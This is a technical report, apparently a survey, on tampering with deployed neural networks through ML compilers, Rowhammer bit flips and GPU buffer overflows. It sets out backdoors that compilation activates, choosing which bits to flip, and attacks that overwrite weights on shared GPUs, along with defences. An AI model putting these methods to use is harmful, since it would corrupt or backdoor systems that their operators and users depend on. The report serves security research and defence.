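# Tampering with AI models through compilers and GPU memory

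## How a trained model becomes running code, and where it can be altered

Lower-stack tampering means changing what an AI model does by altering the software or hardware that runs it, without changing its training. The lower stack is everything beneath the trained model: the compiler that turns the model into machine code, the runtime that loads and starts that code, the driver that lets the operating system control the graphics processor (GPU), and the GPU and its memory. Better-known attacks poison the training data or edit the model before its release. A lower-stack attacker can leave the data and the published model unchanged. The attacker can instead make the compiler produce a program that behaves differently from the model it received, or change a few bits of GPU memory after the model has loaded correctly.

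Both kinds of attack exploit steps that users of AI systems rarely see. A small image classifier is enough to show them.

### From saved weights to a prediction

ResNet-18 is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, distributes a trained copy. PyTorch's *resnet18* documentation page lists 11,689,512 weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model computes. It also lists an accuracy of 69.758% on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

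Before the network runs, a short routine resizes the photograph, cuts out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the colour values. With three colour channels, this gives 150,528 numbers. The first layer, a convolution, slides small grids of weights across the picture and adds up the weighted pixel values at each position. More convolutions follow, with simpler steps in between, and the last layer multiplies 512 intermediate numbers by a table of weights to get 1,000 scores, one for each category. The category with the highest score is the prediction.

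A usable model has two parts, the weights and a description of the operations that use them. Compilers represent that description as a computation graph. In *TVM* (2018), the paper that introduced one of the main machine learning compilers, each node of the graph is an operation or an input, and each edge shows that one operation needs the result of another.

PyTorch can execute the operations one at a time, using a ready-made GPU program called a kernel for each. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* defines a kernel as a function that many GPU threads execute in parallel; it is unrelated to an operating system kernel. A machine learning compiler, such as TVM, XLA, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime or PyTorch's own torch.compile, takes the whole graph and produces optimised code for one chip. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torch.compiler* (2023, last revised September 2026), one component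 of torch.compile captures the graph from the user's Python program and another, TorchInductor, generates the code. Users can replace TorchInductor with TensorRT, TVM or OpenVINO, so the same saved model may pass through different compilers.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides a compiler into a front end and a back end. The front end translates the model into an intermediate representation, the form the compiler works on, and optimises it in ways that do not depend on the chip. The back end translates this into a lower-level representation, adapts it to the hardware and emits machine code. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) adds a middle end between the two, which does most of the optimisation. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes up to three successive representations: a graph of operations, a form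 that spells out parallelism and memory allocation, and the language of the target, such as CUDA for Nvidia GPUs. An attacker could alter the model, and a defender could inspect it, in any of these representations.

Much of the compiler's work is removing unnecessary steps. Constant folding computes in advance whatever depends only on fixed numbers. Operator fusion merges several operations into a single kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, Wen and colleagues found that torch.compile cut the running time of a chain of simple element-by-element operations from 1.101 to 0.134 milliseconds, and its peak memory use from 192 to 32 MB. An attention block, a basic component of language models, got no faster because it already spent most of its time in well-tuned kernels.

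Fusion can also change the weights themselves. In ResNet-18 a batch normalisation follows each convolution, and at prediction time it only multiplies and adds fixed numbers. He and Feng, in *Building a Convolution/Batch Norm fuser with torch.compile*, show how to fold it into the convolution before it. Suppose the convolution has weights W and a constant term b. The normalisation subtracts a mean μ, divides by the square root of a variance σ² plus a tiny constant ε, multiplies by γ and adds β. The merged convolution then has

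W′ = W · γ / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = (b − μ) · γ / √(σ² + ε) + β

The normalisation disappears from the program, and the convolution's weights no longer match the saved file. A defender who compares the weights in GPU memory with the downloaded model may therefore find differences even when nobody has tampered with them.

*torch.export AOTInductor Tutorial for Python runtime (Beta)* (Gunapal, Bao and Yi, 2024) shows the log from compiling ResNet-18 ahead of time. TorchInductor timed seven candidate kernels for the first convolution, and a ready-made library routine was the fastest at 0.0850 milliseconds. For a later convolution, a newly generated kernel took 0.0379 milliseconds, compared with 0.0870 for the library routine. Timings vary between GPUs, so two machines can produce different code for the same model.

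The output is a single package of about 47.5 million bytes. Thirteen small files of GPU machine code take up 188,304 bytes, and nearly all the rest is one library of 47,195,424 bytes. Most of that library must be weights, since the model's 11,689,512 weights take up 46,758,048 bytes at four bytes each. The recipient gets the program and weights together, in a form much harder to read than the original graph. PyTorch also has a prototype that leaves the weights out of the compiled file and loads them at run time.

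To make a prediction, a program on the computer's main processor loads the package, copies the weights and the picture into GPU memory and launches the kernels in order. NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher* calls the main processor's side the host. The weights normally stay in GPU memory between predictions, so a change to them there affects every later prediction until someone reloads the model. Gunapal and colleagues measured 3.36 milliseconds for the first prediction from the finished package, and 3,386 milliseconds when torch.compile had to compile the model first. This difference is a good reason to ship models precompiled, so many users run programs they did not compile themselves.

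### How the hardware stores and rounds numbers

The weights of ResNet-18 are 32-bit floating-point numbers, or FP32. The format resembles scientific notation. One bit holds the sign s, eight bits hold an exponent e, and 23 bits hold the mantissa m, a binary fraction between 0 and 1. Apart from a few special cases, they stand for the value

(−1)^s × (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127)

The number −0.75, for example, equals −1.5 × 2^(−1), so its sign bit is 1, its stored exponent is 126 and its mantissa is 0.5. Large models often use 16-bit formats to save memory. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, while bfloat16 has 8 and 7. In all these formats, changing the last mantissa bit usually has a negligible effect, but changing a high exponent bit can multiply a weight by an enormous factor.

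Most real numbers do not fit into 23 mantissa bits, so the hardware rounds its results, and the order of operations can affect the result. Just above 16,777,216, FP32 can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones first and then adding their sum to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218.

Compilers routinely rearrange arithmetic. Chen and colleagues compiled a toy network that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and fusion simplified it to 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically identical, but their results can differ in the last digits when computed on a chip. These differences are normally harmless, but an attacker can design a model that exploits them.

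### GPU memory and the Rowhammer effect

The driver decides where in the GPU's memory chips a program's data will go. The program requests an allocation, say 47 million bytes for the weights of ResNet-18, and gets back a range of virtual addresses. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia GPUs map these addresses to physical memory. The driver divides memory into pages, usually of 2 MB, so the weights fill about 23 of them. For each program, it sets up page tables, which record the physical page behind each virtual one, along with permissions such as read-only. Whenever a kernel reads or writes a virtual address, a unit on the GPU uses these tables to translate it into a physical one. A program has no address for a page that its tables do not list, which keeps it out of other programs' data.

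The page tables are also stored in GPU memory. A wrong bit in a page table can alter which memory a program is able to reach, a broader effect than altering one number in one model's weights.

This memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. GPUs mainly use two kinds, GDDR in workstation and consumer cards and HBM in most large data-centre AI chips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of GDDR6. Each chip contains 16 banks, and each bank contains thousands of rows of cells that share one row buffer. Before the GPU can read or write data in a row, the memory has to activate that row, which copies its contents into the buffer. The charge in every cell slowly leaks away, so the memory controller continually refreshes the cells. In GDDR6, it refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds.

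Rowhammer is a side effect of packing the cells so tightly. Each activation of a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program activates the same row often enough before the next refresh, cells in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that a stored bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which is called a bit flip. The program has written nothing to the affected row and may have no address for it. Page tables do not prevent this, because they control which addresses a program can use, not the electrical behaviour of the chip.

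Researchers discovered the effect in the memory of ordinary processors more than a decade ago. Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but these circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have bypassed them. Many GPUs also offer error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that memory can detect or repair flipped bits.

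### Backdoors, and what a test of the saved model assumes

Some attackers want to ruin a model's accuracy. Others want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. A backdoored ResNet-18 might classify ordinary photographs as well as the original does, but label any picture as a goldfish if it has a certain small mark in the corner. Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output, and by how little it changes the model's behaviour on other inputs.

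Clifford and colleagues map the places where earlier researchers had planted backdoors, including the training data, the order in which training uses the data, the network's architecture, the weights, the compiled binary, and the parameters of a model that is already running. Existing defences mostly examine the training data, the saved model or the training procedure.

A test of the saved model examines one function, M, which turns an input x into scores. The user runs the compiled program, which computes a function C. The result of the test carries over only if C and M agree, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards of agreement:

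- *Semantic equivalence:* C(x) = M(x) for every possible input.
- *Decision equivalence:* both give the same top category for every possible input, even if the scores differ.
- *Observable decision equivalence:* both give the same top category for every input in a finite sample.

Running the two programs side by side can establish only observable decision equivalence. Chen and colleagues did this for three image classifiers and three compilers, on a CPU and on a GPU, with 100 randomly chosen test images each time. In every combination, the scores differed slightly but all the predictions agreed. Wen and colleagues also found close agreement, with no output off by more than 0.000055, but they point out that matching results on sampled inputs do not prove the compiled program correct. This gap is serious for backdoors, because a random sample of photographs will almost never contain a trigger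 designed to be rare.

Compiled programs have also gone wrong in commercial use without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded its Claude language models' answers in August and September 2025. One involved XLA, the compiler Anthropic uses for Google's TPU chips. Claude computed the probabilities of possible next words in a 16-bit format, and XLA converted some of the operations to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the program then got different results for which word was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that word. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. When its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a separate bug in a fast routine for finding the most probable words. The routine returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

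The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were enabled. Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, but its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If ordinary testing can miss a fault that occurs at random, it is unlikely to catch a change that has no effect until it is triggered.

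### Four attacker positions

What an attacker can achieve depends on the access they start with. The research covers four main positions.

| Position | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The weights and the computation graph, before release | The user's compiler, machine and memory |
| Someone who controls the compiler | The compiled program, including any weights packed into it | The training data and the developer's original model |
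| Co-tenant on the GPU | Its own GPU memory and, on vulnerable hardware, single bits in nearby rows | Other programs' memory by normal reads and writes, the compiler, files on the host |
| Someone with privileged access to the host | Almost everything on that machine, including the driver, page tables, stored programs and weights in memory | The developer's original and copies on other machines |

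An attacker who supplies the model needs no access to the victim's computer. Developers routinely build on models from strangers, and Chen and colleagues found one on the sharing site HuggingFace with over 220 million downloads. But the user can examine the model at leisure before compiling it, and may discover a backdoor that already works in the saved model. A more careful attacker would supply a model whose backdoor stays inactive until a later step, such as compilation, switches it on.

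Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to attack through the compiler. The user may download a model that the attacker has already compiled. The user may install a compiler, or send the model to a commercial compilation service, without auditing the code. Or the attacker might contribute a new optimisation, or support for a new chip, to a well-known compiler and hide malicious code in it. This last route depends on how carefully the compiler's maintainers review contributions. Clifford and colleagues consider it realistic and cite a malicious dependency that someone added to PyTorch when it had more than 15 million downloads a month. An attacker who controls the compiler has access to the whole graph, can insert new operations into it, and does not need to be present when the program runs.

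A co-tenant is another customer or program that uses the same physical GPU. Programs may take turns on the GPU or, in some cloud set-ups, run at the same time. On a workstation with a single owner, any program without administrator rights is in much the same position. The co-tenant launches ordinary kernels, and its page tables confine it to its own allocations, but its data may lie in memory rows next to someone else's. How useful this is to an attacker depends on the hardware. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports bit flips on an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, but none on an A100 with HBM2e or on a laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6. The co-tenant is also limited to the cells that are weak on a particular card, whereas a supplier can set every weight to any value.

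Privileged access to the host means having the powers of an administrator or of the operating system itself. Lin and colleagues, in *GPUBreach*, count a program as privileged on the GPU if it can do what the driver does, such as reading and writing any GPU memory or issuing control commands. The driver allocates memory, writes the page tables and enforces the separation between programs, so an attacker with these powers can overwrite weights directly, without using Rowhammer. They can also replace the compiled program on disk. Many computers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU may access. It protects the host from improper access by the GPU, but does little to protect the GPU from an attacker who already controls the host. A defence against this attacker must rely on something the attacker does not control. One candidate is attestation,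 signed evidence from the hardware about which code and configuration a machine has loaded.

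## 2019 to 2021: a few changed bits ruin a neural network

Until 2019, researchers generally expected neural networks to tolerate small errors in their weights. Engineers routinely shrink networks by pruning, which deletes a large share of the weights, and accuracy falls only gradually as they delete more. Slight random noise in the weights also does little harm. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. An attacker who could change only a few bits therefore seemed unlikely to do serious damage.

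Those experiments measured the effect of random or gradual changes. An attacker instead looks for the most damaging bit to flip, and flipping a single bit in a floating-point number can change its value enormously.

### One bit in the exponent

Take a weight of 0.5 in FP16, which works like FP32 except that the hardware subtracts 15 from the stored exponent instead of 127. Since 0.5 = 1 × 2^(14 − 15), the five-bit exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. Other flips in the same weight do far less:

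| Flipped bit | New value of the weight 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| Last mantissa bit | 0.50049 |

In FP32, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent instead of 16, so 0.5 becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

Nearly every weight can have its top exponent bit flipped from 0 to 1, because trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, and any weight smaller than 2 in absolute value has a 0 in that position. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent only moves the weight closer to zero, which resembles pruning a single weight. Every damaging flip that Hong and colleagues counted in five networks went from 0 to 1. Real memory can produce such flips. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports Rowhammer flips in both directions in ordinary DDR4 chips, and *GPUHammer* reports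 flips of the top exponent bit in FP16 weights on a real GPU.

Suppose the damaged weight belongs to the first convolution of ResNet-18. Each output value of that layer is the sum of 147 products of a weight and a pixel value. If the pixel value is 0.8, the damaged weight contributes 26,214 instead of 0.4, and the other 146 products barely affect the sum. Because the layer applies the same weights across the whole picture, the error fills one channel of the output.

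The next convolution combines all the channels it receives, so the error spreads to nearly every channel. Even a small weight of 0.02 turns 26,214 into 524, which is still far larger than the normal values. Batch normalisation does not correct this, because its fixed numbers are set for undamaged values. By the last layer, the 1,000 scores depend mainly on the damaged weight and very little on the photograph. In FP16, some sums may also exceed 65,504, the largest finite number in the format, and overflow to infinity.

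### How many weights are vulnerable

Hong and colleagues set out to count the weights that can do this. They examined 19 image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) or ImageNet. In eight small digit classifiers, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. Doing the same for VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 weights.

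They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy, for example by lowering it from 76% to below 68.4%. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every network had at least one weight where flipping a single bit removed more than 90% of the accuracy.

The share is close to half because of ReLU, a step that follows most layers and replaces negative values with zero. When a flip makes a negative weight enormous, it usually produces enormous negative values, which ReLU removes. Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing ReLU in one digit classifier with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through. The vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. Dropout and batch normalisation, two training techniques that tend to keep weights small, lowered the vulnerable share by at most 6.3 percentage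 points.

Hong and colleagues simulated their Rowhammer attacks using a database of real bit flips in 12 memory set-ups, because they expected results from their own memory chips to be hard to generalise. In one simulation, the attacker could not control where in the victim program's memory the flips landed. They ran this attack 25 times per set-up on the network VGG16, with up to 300 attempts per run. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs damaged the network, ranging from 24 on the most susceptible memory down to 1. The program crashed in only 6 of all 300 runs, so a victim would usually get wrong answers and no error message.

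An attacker who can choose which bit to flip does much better, but has to know the weights. Attackers can often get some of them from a public network, because many companies build their models by keeping the early layers of one unchanged and retraining only the rest. Hong and colleagues found that every vulnerable weight in the unchanged layers of the public network was also vulnerable in the model built from it.

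### Why quantised networks need several flips

Hong and colleagues also found an apparent remedy in quantisation, which many developers use to save memory and time by storing each weight as a small integer. Converting a digit classifier to 8-bit integers reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 49% to zero, and accuracy only from 99.24% to 99.03%.

The reason lies in how the integer represents the weight. All the weights in a layer share a step size Δ, and each weight equals Δ times an integer n between −128 and 127. The eight bits b7 to b0 stand for

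n = −128 × b7 + 64 × b6 + 32 × b5 + … + 2 × b1 + b0

The quantiser sets Δ so that the layer's largest weight corresponds to 127. If that weight is 1.27, then Δ is 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 becomes the integer 5, or 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, or −123, so the weight becomes −1.23. This is a large error for one weight, but no flip can push a weight far outside the range of the others in its layer. The network adds up dozens or hundreds of products, so one such error usually makes little difference. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) reports a test of quantised networks in which a single flip caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time.

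To ruin a quantised network, an attacker needs several bit flips that reinforce one another. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced progressive bit search, a method for choosing them. The method uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, to increase that error rather than reduce it as training does. It selects one damaging flip, applies it, and recalculates before selecting the next, because each flip alters the values that later layers receive and so changes which bits matter most. The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of test images, but not the training data.

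Rakin and colleagues tried this on an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, whose weights take up about 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than 1%. The old belief that quantised networks tolerate random errors was therefore correct, but a few chosen errors can ruin them.

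An attacker who also influences training needs fewer bit flips. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) describes how such an attacker can release a quantised model that behaves normally and passes various detection methods, but becomes malicious after one more flip on average.

### DeepHammer: an attack on real memory

Progressive bit search can pick any bit in the network, whereas Rowhammer can flip bits only in the weak cells of a particular memory module. Yao and colleagues therefore restricted the search to bits that the attacker could flip. They ran quantised networks on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory. The attacker knew the network's weights and ran an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the same machine.

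The attack reduced the accuracy of 12 combinations of network and dataset to about the level of random guessing or below, with 2 to 24 bit flips each. MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, fell from 72.01% to 0.19% accuracy on ImageNet after two flips. ResNet-50 fell from 75.56% to 0.17% after 23. Two of the combinations involved networks that recognise spoken commands, so the weakness was not limited to image recognition.

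Each attack took less than ten minutes, but the attacker first had to map the memory's weak cells, which took about five hours per bank. Flipping extra bits by accident partly undid the damage.

The memory that Yao and colleagues used was highly susceptible, with about 600,000 flippable bits. They repeated the analysis with random subsets of those bits to simulate less susceptible memory. With only 0.1% of the bits available, the attack still ruined two of four networks, but it fell short on VGG-16 and failed on ResNet-20. ResNet-20 is small, and its weights fill so few memory pages that the attacker had few choices. The danger to a network therefore depends on how susceptible the memory is as well as on the network itself.

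### Networks that tolerate flipped bits

Researchers first tried to make the networks themselves more robust, because this required no new hardware and would work no matter how the attacker flipped the bits. They focused mostly on limiting the values that pass between layers, retraining the network, enlarging it, and reducing each weight to a single bit.

Hong and colleagues tested the first by replacing ReLU with ReLU6, which also caps values at 6. In AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 2.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 56.52% to 39.80%. When they instead set each layer's limit to the largest value it produced on ordinary images, accuracy stayed the same and 5.3% of the weights remained vulnerable. The last layer stayed exposed because it has no ReLU to replace. Clipping works against extreme values, which attacks on quantised networks do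 not need. Yao and colleagues ruined MobileNet-V2 with two bit flips, although its standard design already uses ReLU6.

Retraining can remove the weights that progressive bit search exploits most. *ZeBRA* (2021) explains that the search tends to flip the top bit of weights near zero, which turns an integer of 0 into −128. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) proposed piece-wise clustering, a training penalty that gathers the weights into one positive and one negative group and leaves few near zero. They also proposed training networks with binary weights, which can take only two values. With these defences, an attacker needed 19.3 times as many flips to ruin ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many to ruin VGG-11. Rakin and colleagues found that adversarial training, which prepares a network for deliberately misleading images,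 did not stop their attack.

Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RA-BNN*, went further and made the values passed between layers binary as well. An error then reaches the next layer only if it is large enough to switch a value from one state to the other. This alone reduced ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 82.33%, so they widened the layers to recover most of the loss. They compared the result with earlier defences on the same network and dataset:

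| Version of ResNet-20 | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed to reach the level of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, no defence | 91.71% | 20 |
| Piece-wise clustering | 90.02% | 42 |
| 16 times the capacity | 93.7% | 49 |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 |
| RA-BNN | 90.18% | 2,519 |

In this comparison, binary weights multiplied the number of flips by about 4.5, well short of the 19.3 that He and colleagues reported for ResNet-20, so the benefit evidently depends on the details of the test. RA-BNN did much better, and Rakin and colleagues argued that its protection was enough in practice. Earlier Rowhammer work had taken about 95 hours to flip 91 bits in well-protected memory, and at that rate 5,000 flips would take seven months. But on ImageNet, RA-BNN's accuracy before any attack was 60.9%, compared with 69.1% for the 8-bit network. It also gave less protection against an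 attacker with a different goal, since forcing ResNet-20 to put every picture into one chosen category took only 226 flips.

Other attackers used more flips or chose them better. The attack in *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) makes a network put selected pictures into a category the attacker chooses. It still succeeded more than 97% of the time, with about twice as many flips against clustering and five times as many against binary weights. The attack in *ZeBRA* uses no real test images and still needs fewer flips than progressive bit search against clustered networks. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) reports 100% success against both clustering and networks of double width. These defences made attacks harder, which matters when each flip is difficult to obtain, but did not prevent them.

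### What later work changed

The flip counts from 2019 to 2021 are dated. They describe networks that are small by current standards, most of them image classifiers, and the attacks on real hardware targeted DDR3, an old type of computer memory, rather than GPU memory. Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) tested three reasoning language models on 50 mathematics questions. Flipping one chosen top exponent bit reduced each model's accuracy to 0%. Flipping a random top exponent bit reduced the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. Galil and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already write to the weights, so their results show how fragile the models are, not how hard it is to reach the memory.

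Galil and colleagues also corrected a conclusion by Hong and colleagues, who had found no serious damage from flipping a sign bit, which changes a typical weight by at most two. Hong and colleagues had based this on small networks, and on ImageNet they tested only flips in the exponent. Galil and colleagues found that two sign flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet and reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 78% to 0%. Random sign flips, by contrast, made little consistent difference in many image classifiers, even when 100,000 bits were flipped.

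Sign flips also defeat some newer defences. One of them, weight scaling, stores each weight w as c × w, where c is a large constant, and divides by c before use, so any fixed amount added to the stored number shrinks by a factor of c. A sign flip turns c × w into −c × w, and the division returns −w, just as it would without the defence. Galil and colleagues also got around binary weights and a scheme that stores each weight with redundant bits. In the redundant-bit scheme, the attacker changes enough bits that the decoder returns a different valid weight with the opposite sign.

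Another option is to protect only the most important bits, but the results depend on how many are protected. Yao and colleagues assumed that the operating system could protect the bits their search had found, then searched again. After ten rounds the attack was hardly weaker, because the network had so many other vulnerable bits. Galil and colleagues protected far more, about 1% of all weights, and tested each network against up to ten flips chosen by progressive bit search. The average loss of accuracy fell from 88.87% to zero on ResNet-18 and from 93.87% to 1.30% on ResNet-50, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.30%. Such protection needs redundant copies or error-correcting codes for the chosen bits. Checksums on the weights instead detect a change so that the operator can reload the model.

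## 2021 to 2025: memory errors and shared GPUs expose models to other programs

A Rowhammer attacker can flip only the bits that are weak in a particular memory chip. A programming error in GPU software can give an attacker much more freedom, even when the chips work perfectly. In the worst case, the attacker can write any value to any number of weights. The attacker may not need any of the four positions described earlier, because a specially prepared input can be enough, and any user of an online service can send one.

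### How a program overwrites its own data

A buffer is a block of memory that a program reserves for data, such as a picture. A buffer overflow happens when the program writes past the end of the buffer and changes whatever is stored there. Suppose a kernel reserves a buffer for 64 numbers and copies a user's input into it without checking the length. If the user sends 80 numbers, the last 16 overwrite neighbouring data.

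Page tables do not stop this, because the program is writing to its own memory. In *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) placed two small buffers next to each other on an Nvidia GPU and wrote past the end of the first. A write just past the end did no harm, because each buffer started at a multiple of 512 bytes, which left unused space after the first. A write farther away but within the same 2 MB region changed other data and produced no error. The GPU stopped the kernel only when a write crossed a 2 MB boundary.

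Lee and colleagues suspect that the GPU checks memory accesses by page rather than by buffer. A page can hold many buffers. For example, the 9,408 weights in the first convolution of ResNet-18 take up less than 38,000 bytes.

An overflow can also let an attacker take control of the program. When a kernel calls a function, the GPU sometimes stores the return address, which is where execution continues after the function ends, in memory beside the function's data. An attacker who overwrites this address decides which instructions run next. These can be instructions in the attacker's input (code injection) or short fragments of code already in memory that the attacker strings together (return-oriented programming).

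### Protections that GPUs lacked

Ordinary computers have long had defences against both techniques. The operating system prevents memory pages from being both writable and executable, so the processor won't run an attacker's input as code. It also loads code and data at random addresses, so it is hard for an attacker to know where to jump. Compilers add stack canaries, secret values placed next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address usually overwrites the canary first, and the program then stops.

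GPUs got such protections late. According to Lee and colleagues, when GPUs mainly drew graphics, people regarded them as passive devices and relied on the IOMMU to isolate them from the rest of the computer. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, extends C and C++, which do not check whether a memory access stays inside its buffer. Such checks also add a lot of overhead on a GPU, where thousands of threads access memory at once.

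Two studies from 2016 found that buffer overflows could occur on Nvidia GPUs, but concluded that the classic ways of exploiting them would not work. This conclusion rested on the belief that the GPU kept return addresses in a hidden place and separated code from data.

*GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found both conclusions wrong for GPUs from 2017 onwards. Functions sometimes stored the return address among their ordinary variables. The GPU ran data as code, and programs could overwrite code. Nvidia's page tables had no setting to make a page non-executable. They had a read-only setting that worked when Guo and colleagues switched it on, but the driver left it off even for code. Nvidia had not adopted stack canaries either.

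Nvidia supported random addresses, but its driver always loaded one library at the same address. That library contained code fragments an attacker could use to read and write memory. Randomisation also had no effect on virtual machines that shared a GPU through Nvidia's vGPU software.

Guo and colleagues confirmed these weaknesses on five GPUs, from the V100 data-centre card to the consumer RTX 4090, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024. They also found that one thread could change another thread's supposedly private memory through a second address. All of these effects stayed within a single program, so an attacker who exploits an overflow has to make the victim's own program do the damage.

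### Two attacks on neural networks

Park and colleagues published the first such attack on deep learning frameworks in 2021 and called it the Mind Control attack. They attacked models running in TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe on two older consumer cards, a GTX 950 and a GTX 1050. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the attacker first sends an input that overflows a buffer in GPU memory and overwrites a stored function pointer or return address, which lets the attacker run their own code on the GPU. The attack then has a search phase and a downgrade phase, after which the model's predictions are no better than random guesses.

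Guo and colleagues ran their attack on an A100, a data-centre GPU, in a virtual machine like those cloud providers offer. The victim was a PyTorch program that classified pictures for remote users, and the attacker was one of those users. The researchers assumed the attacker knew where the weights were in memory. An oversized picture overflowed a buffer during preprocessing, and the GPU then ran instructions that overwrote weights in the network's first layer. The altered weights stayed in memory, so one malicious request could corrupt the answers given to every later user.

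The table compares the model's accuracy after two versions of the attack had each overwritten 10% or all of the first layer's weights. With code injection, the attacker could choose the new values and made them large. With return-oriented programming, the attacker could choose which weights to overwrite but not their new values.

| Network and dataset | Before | Chosen values, 10% | Chosen values, all | Unchosen values, 10% | Unchosen values, all |
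|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

As in the earlier work on bit flips, very large weights did the most damage. The unchosen values happened to be small and close to the originals, so the networks usually kept working until the attacker had replaced most of the layer. Three small language models from the Flan-T5 family gave similar results. Chosen values reduced them to random guessing, while unchosen values lowered the largest model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 42.0% to 35.0% at worst.

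Guo and colleagues measured only the loss of accuracy. An attacker who can write chosen values to chosen weights could in principle also install a backdoor, but would first have to work out which weights to change.

Such an attack is a practical threat only if real software contains a suitable error. Guo and colleagues found none in the deep learning frameworks and planted the overflow in their victim program. Automated testing by other researchers had found crashes and wrong results in the frameworks' GPU code, but no memory error that an attacker could exploit. Guo and colleagues still think such errors probably exist, citing an earlier survey of 175 GPU programs that found 13 buffer overflows in seven of them, and a 2022 overflow in the Chrome browser that a malicious web page could exploit.

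The error would also have to be in a function that stores its return address in memory. The compiler usually keeps this address in a register, where an overflow can't reach it, and moves it to memory only when a function calls itself or has too many variables. Functions in Nvidia's heavily optimised neural network libraries almost never store it in memory. In *GPUArmor*, Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2026) examined 28 kernels from scientific, telecommunications and graphics programs and found none that used the part of memory where return addresses are stored. Custom code for preparing users' inputs seems a more likely weak point than the standard matrix routines.

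Guo and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia in October 2023, and Nvidia acknowledged them. The researchers recommended that the driver make code pages read-only, that future GPUs support non-executable pages, and that Nvidia randomise the address of the remaining library. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025), a study of return-oriented programming on Nvidia GPUs, still called for urgent protections designed for GPUs.

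### Reading another user's data

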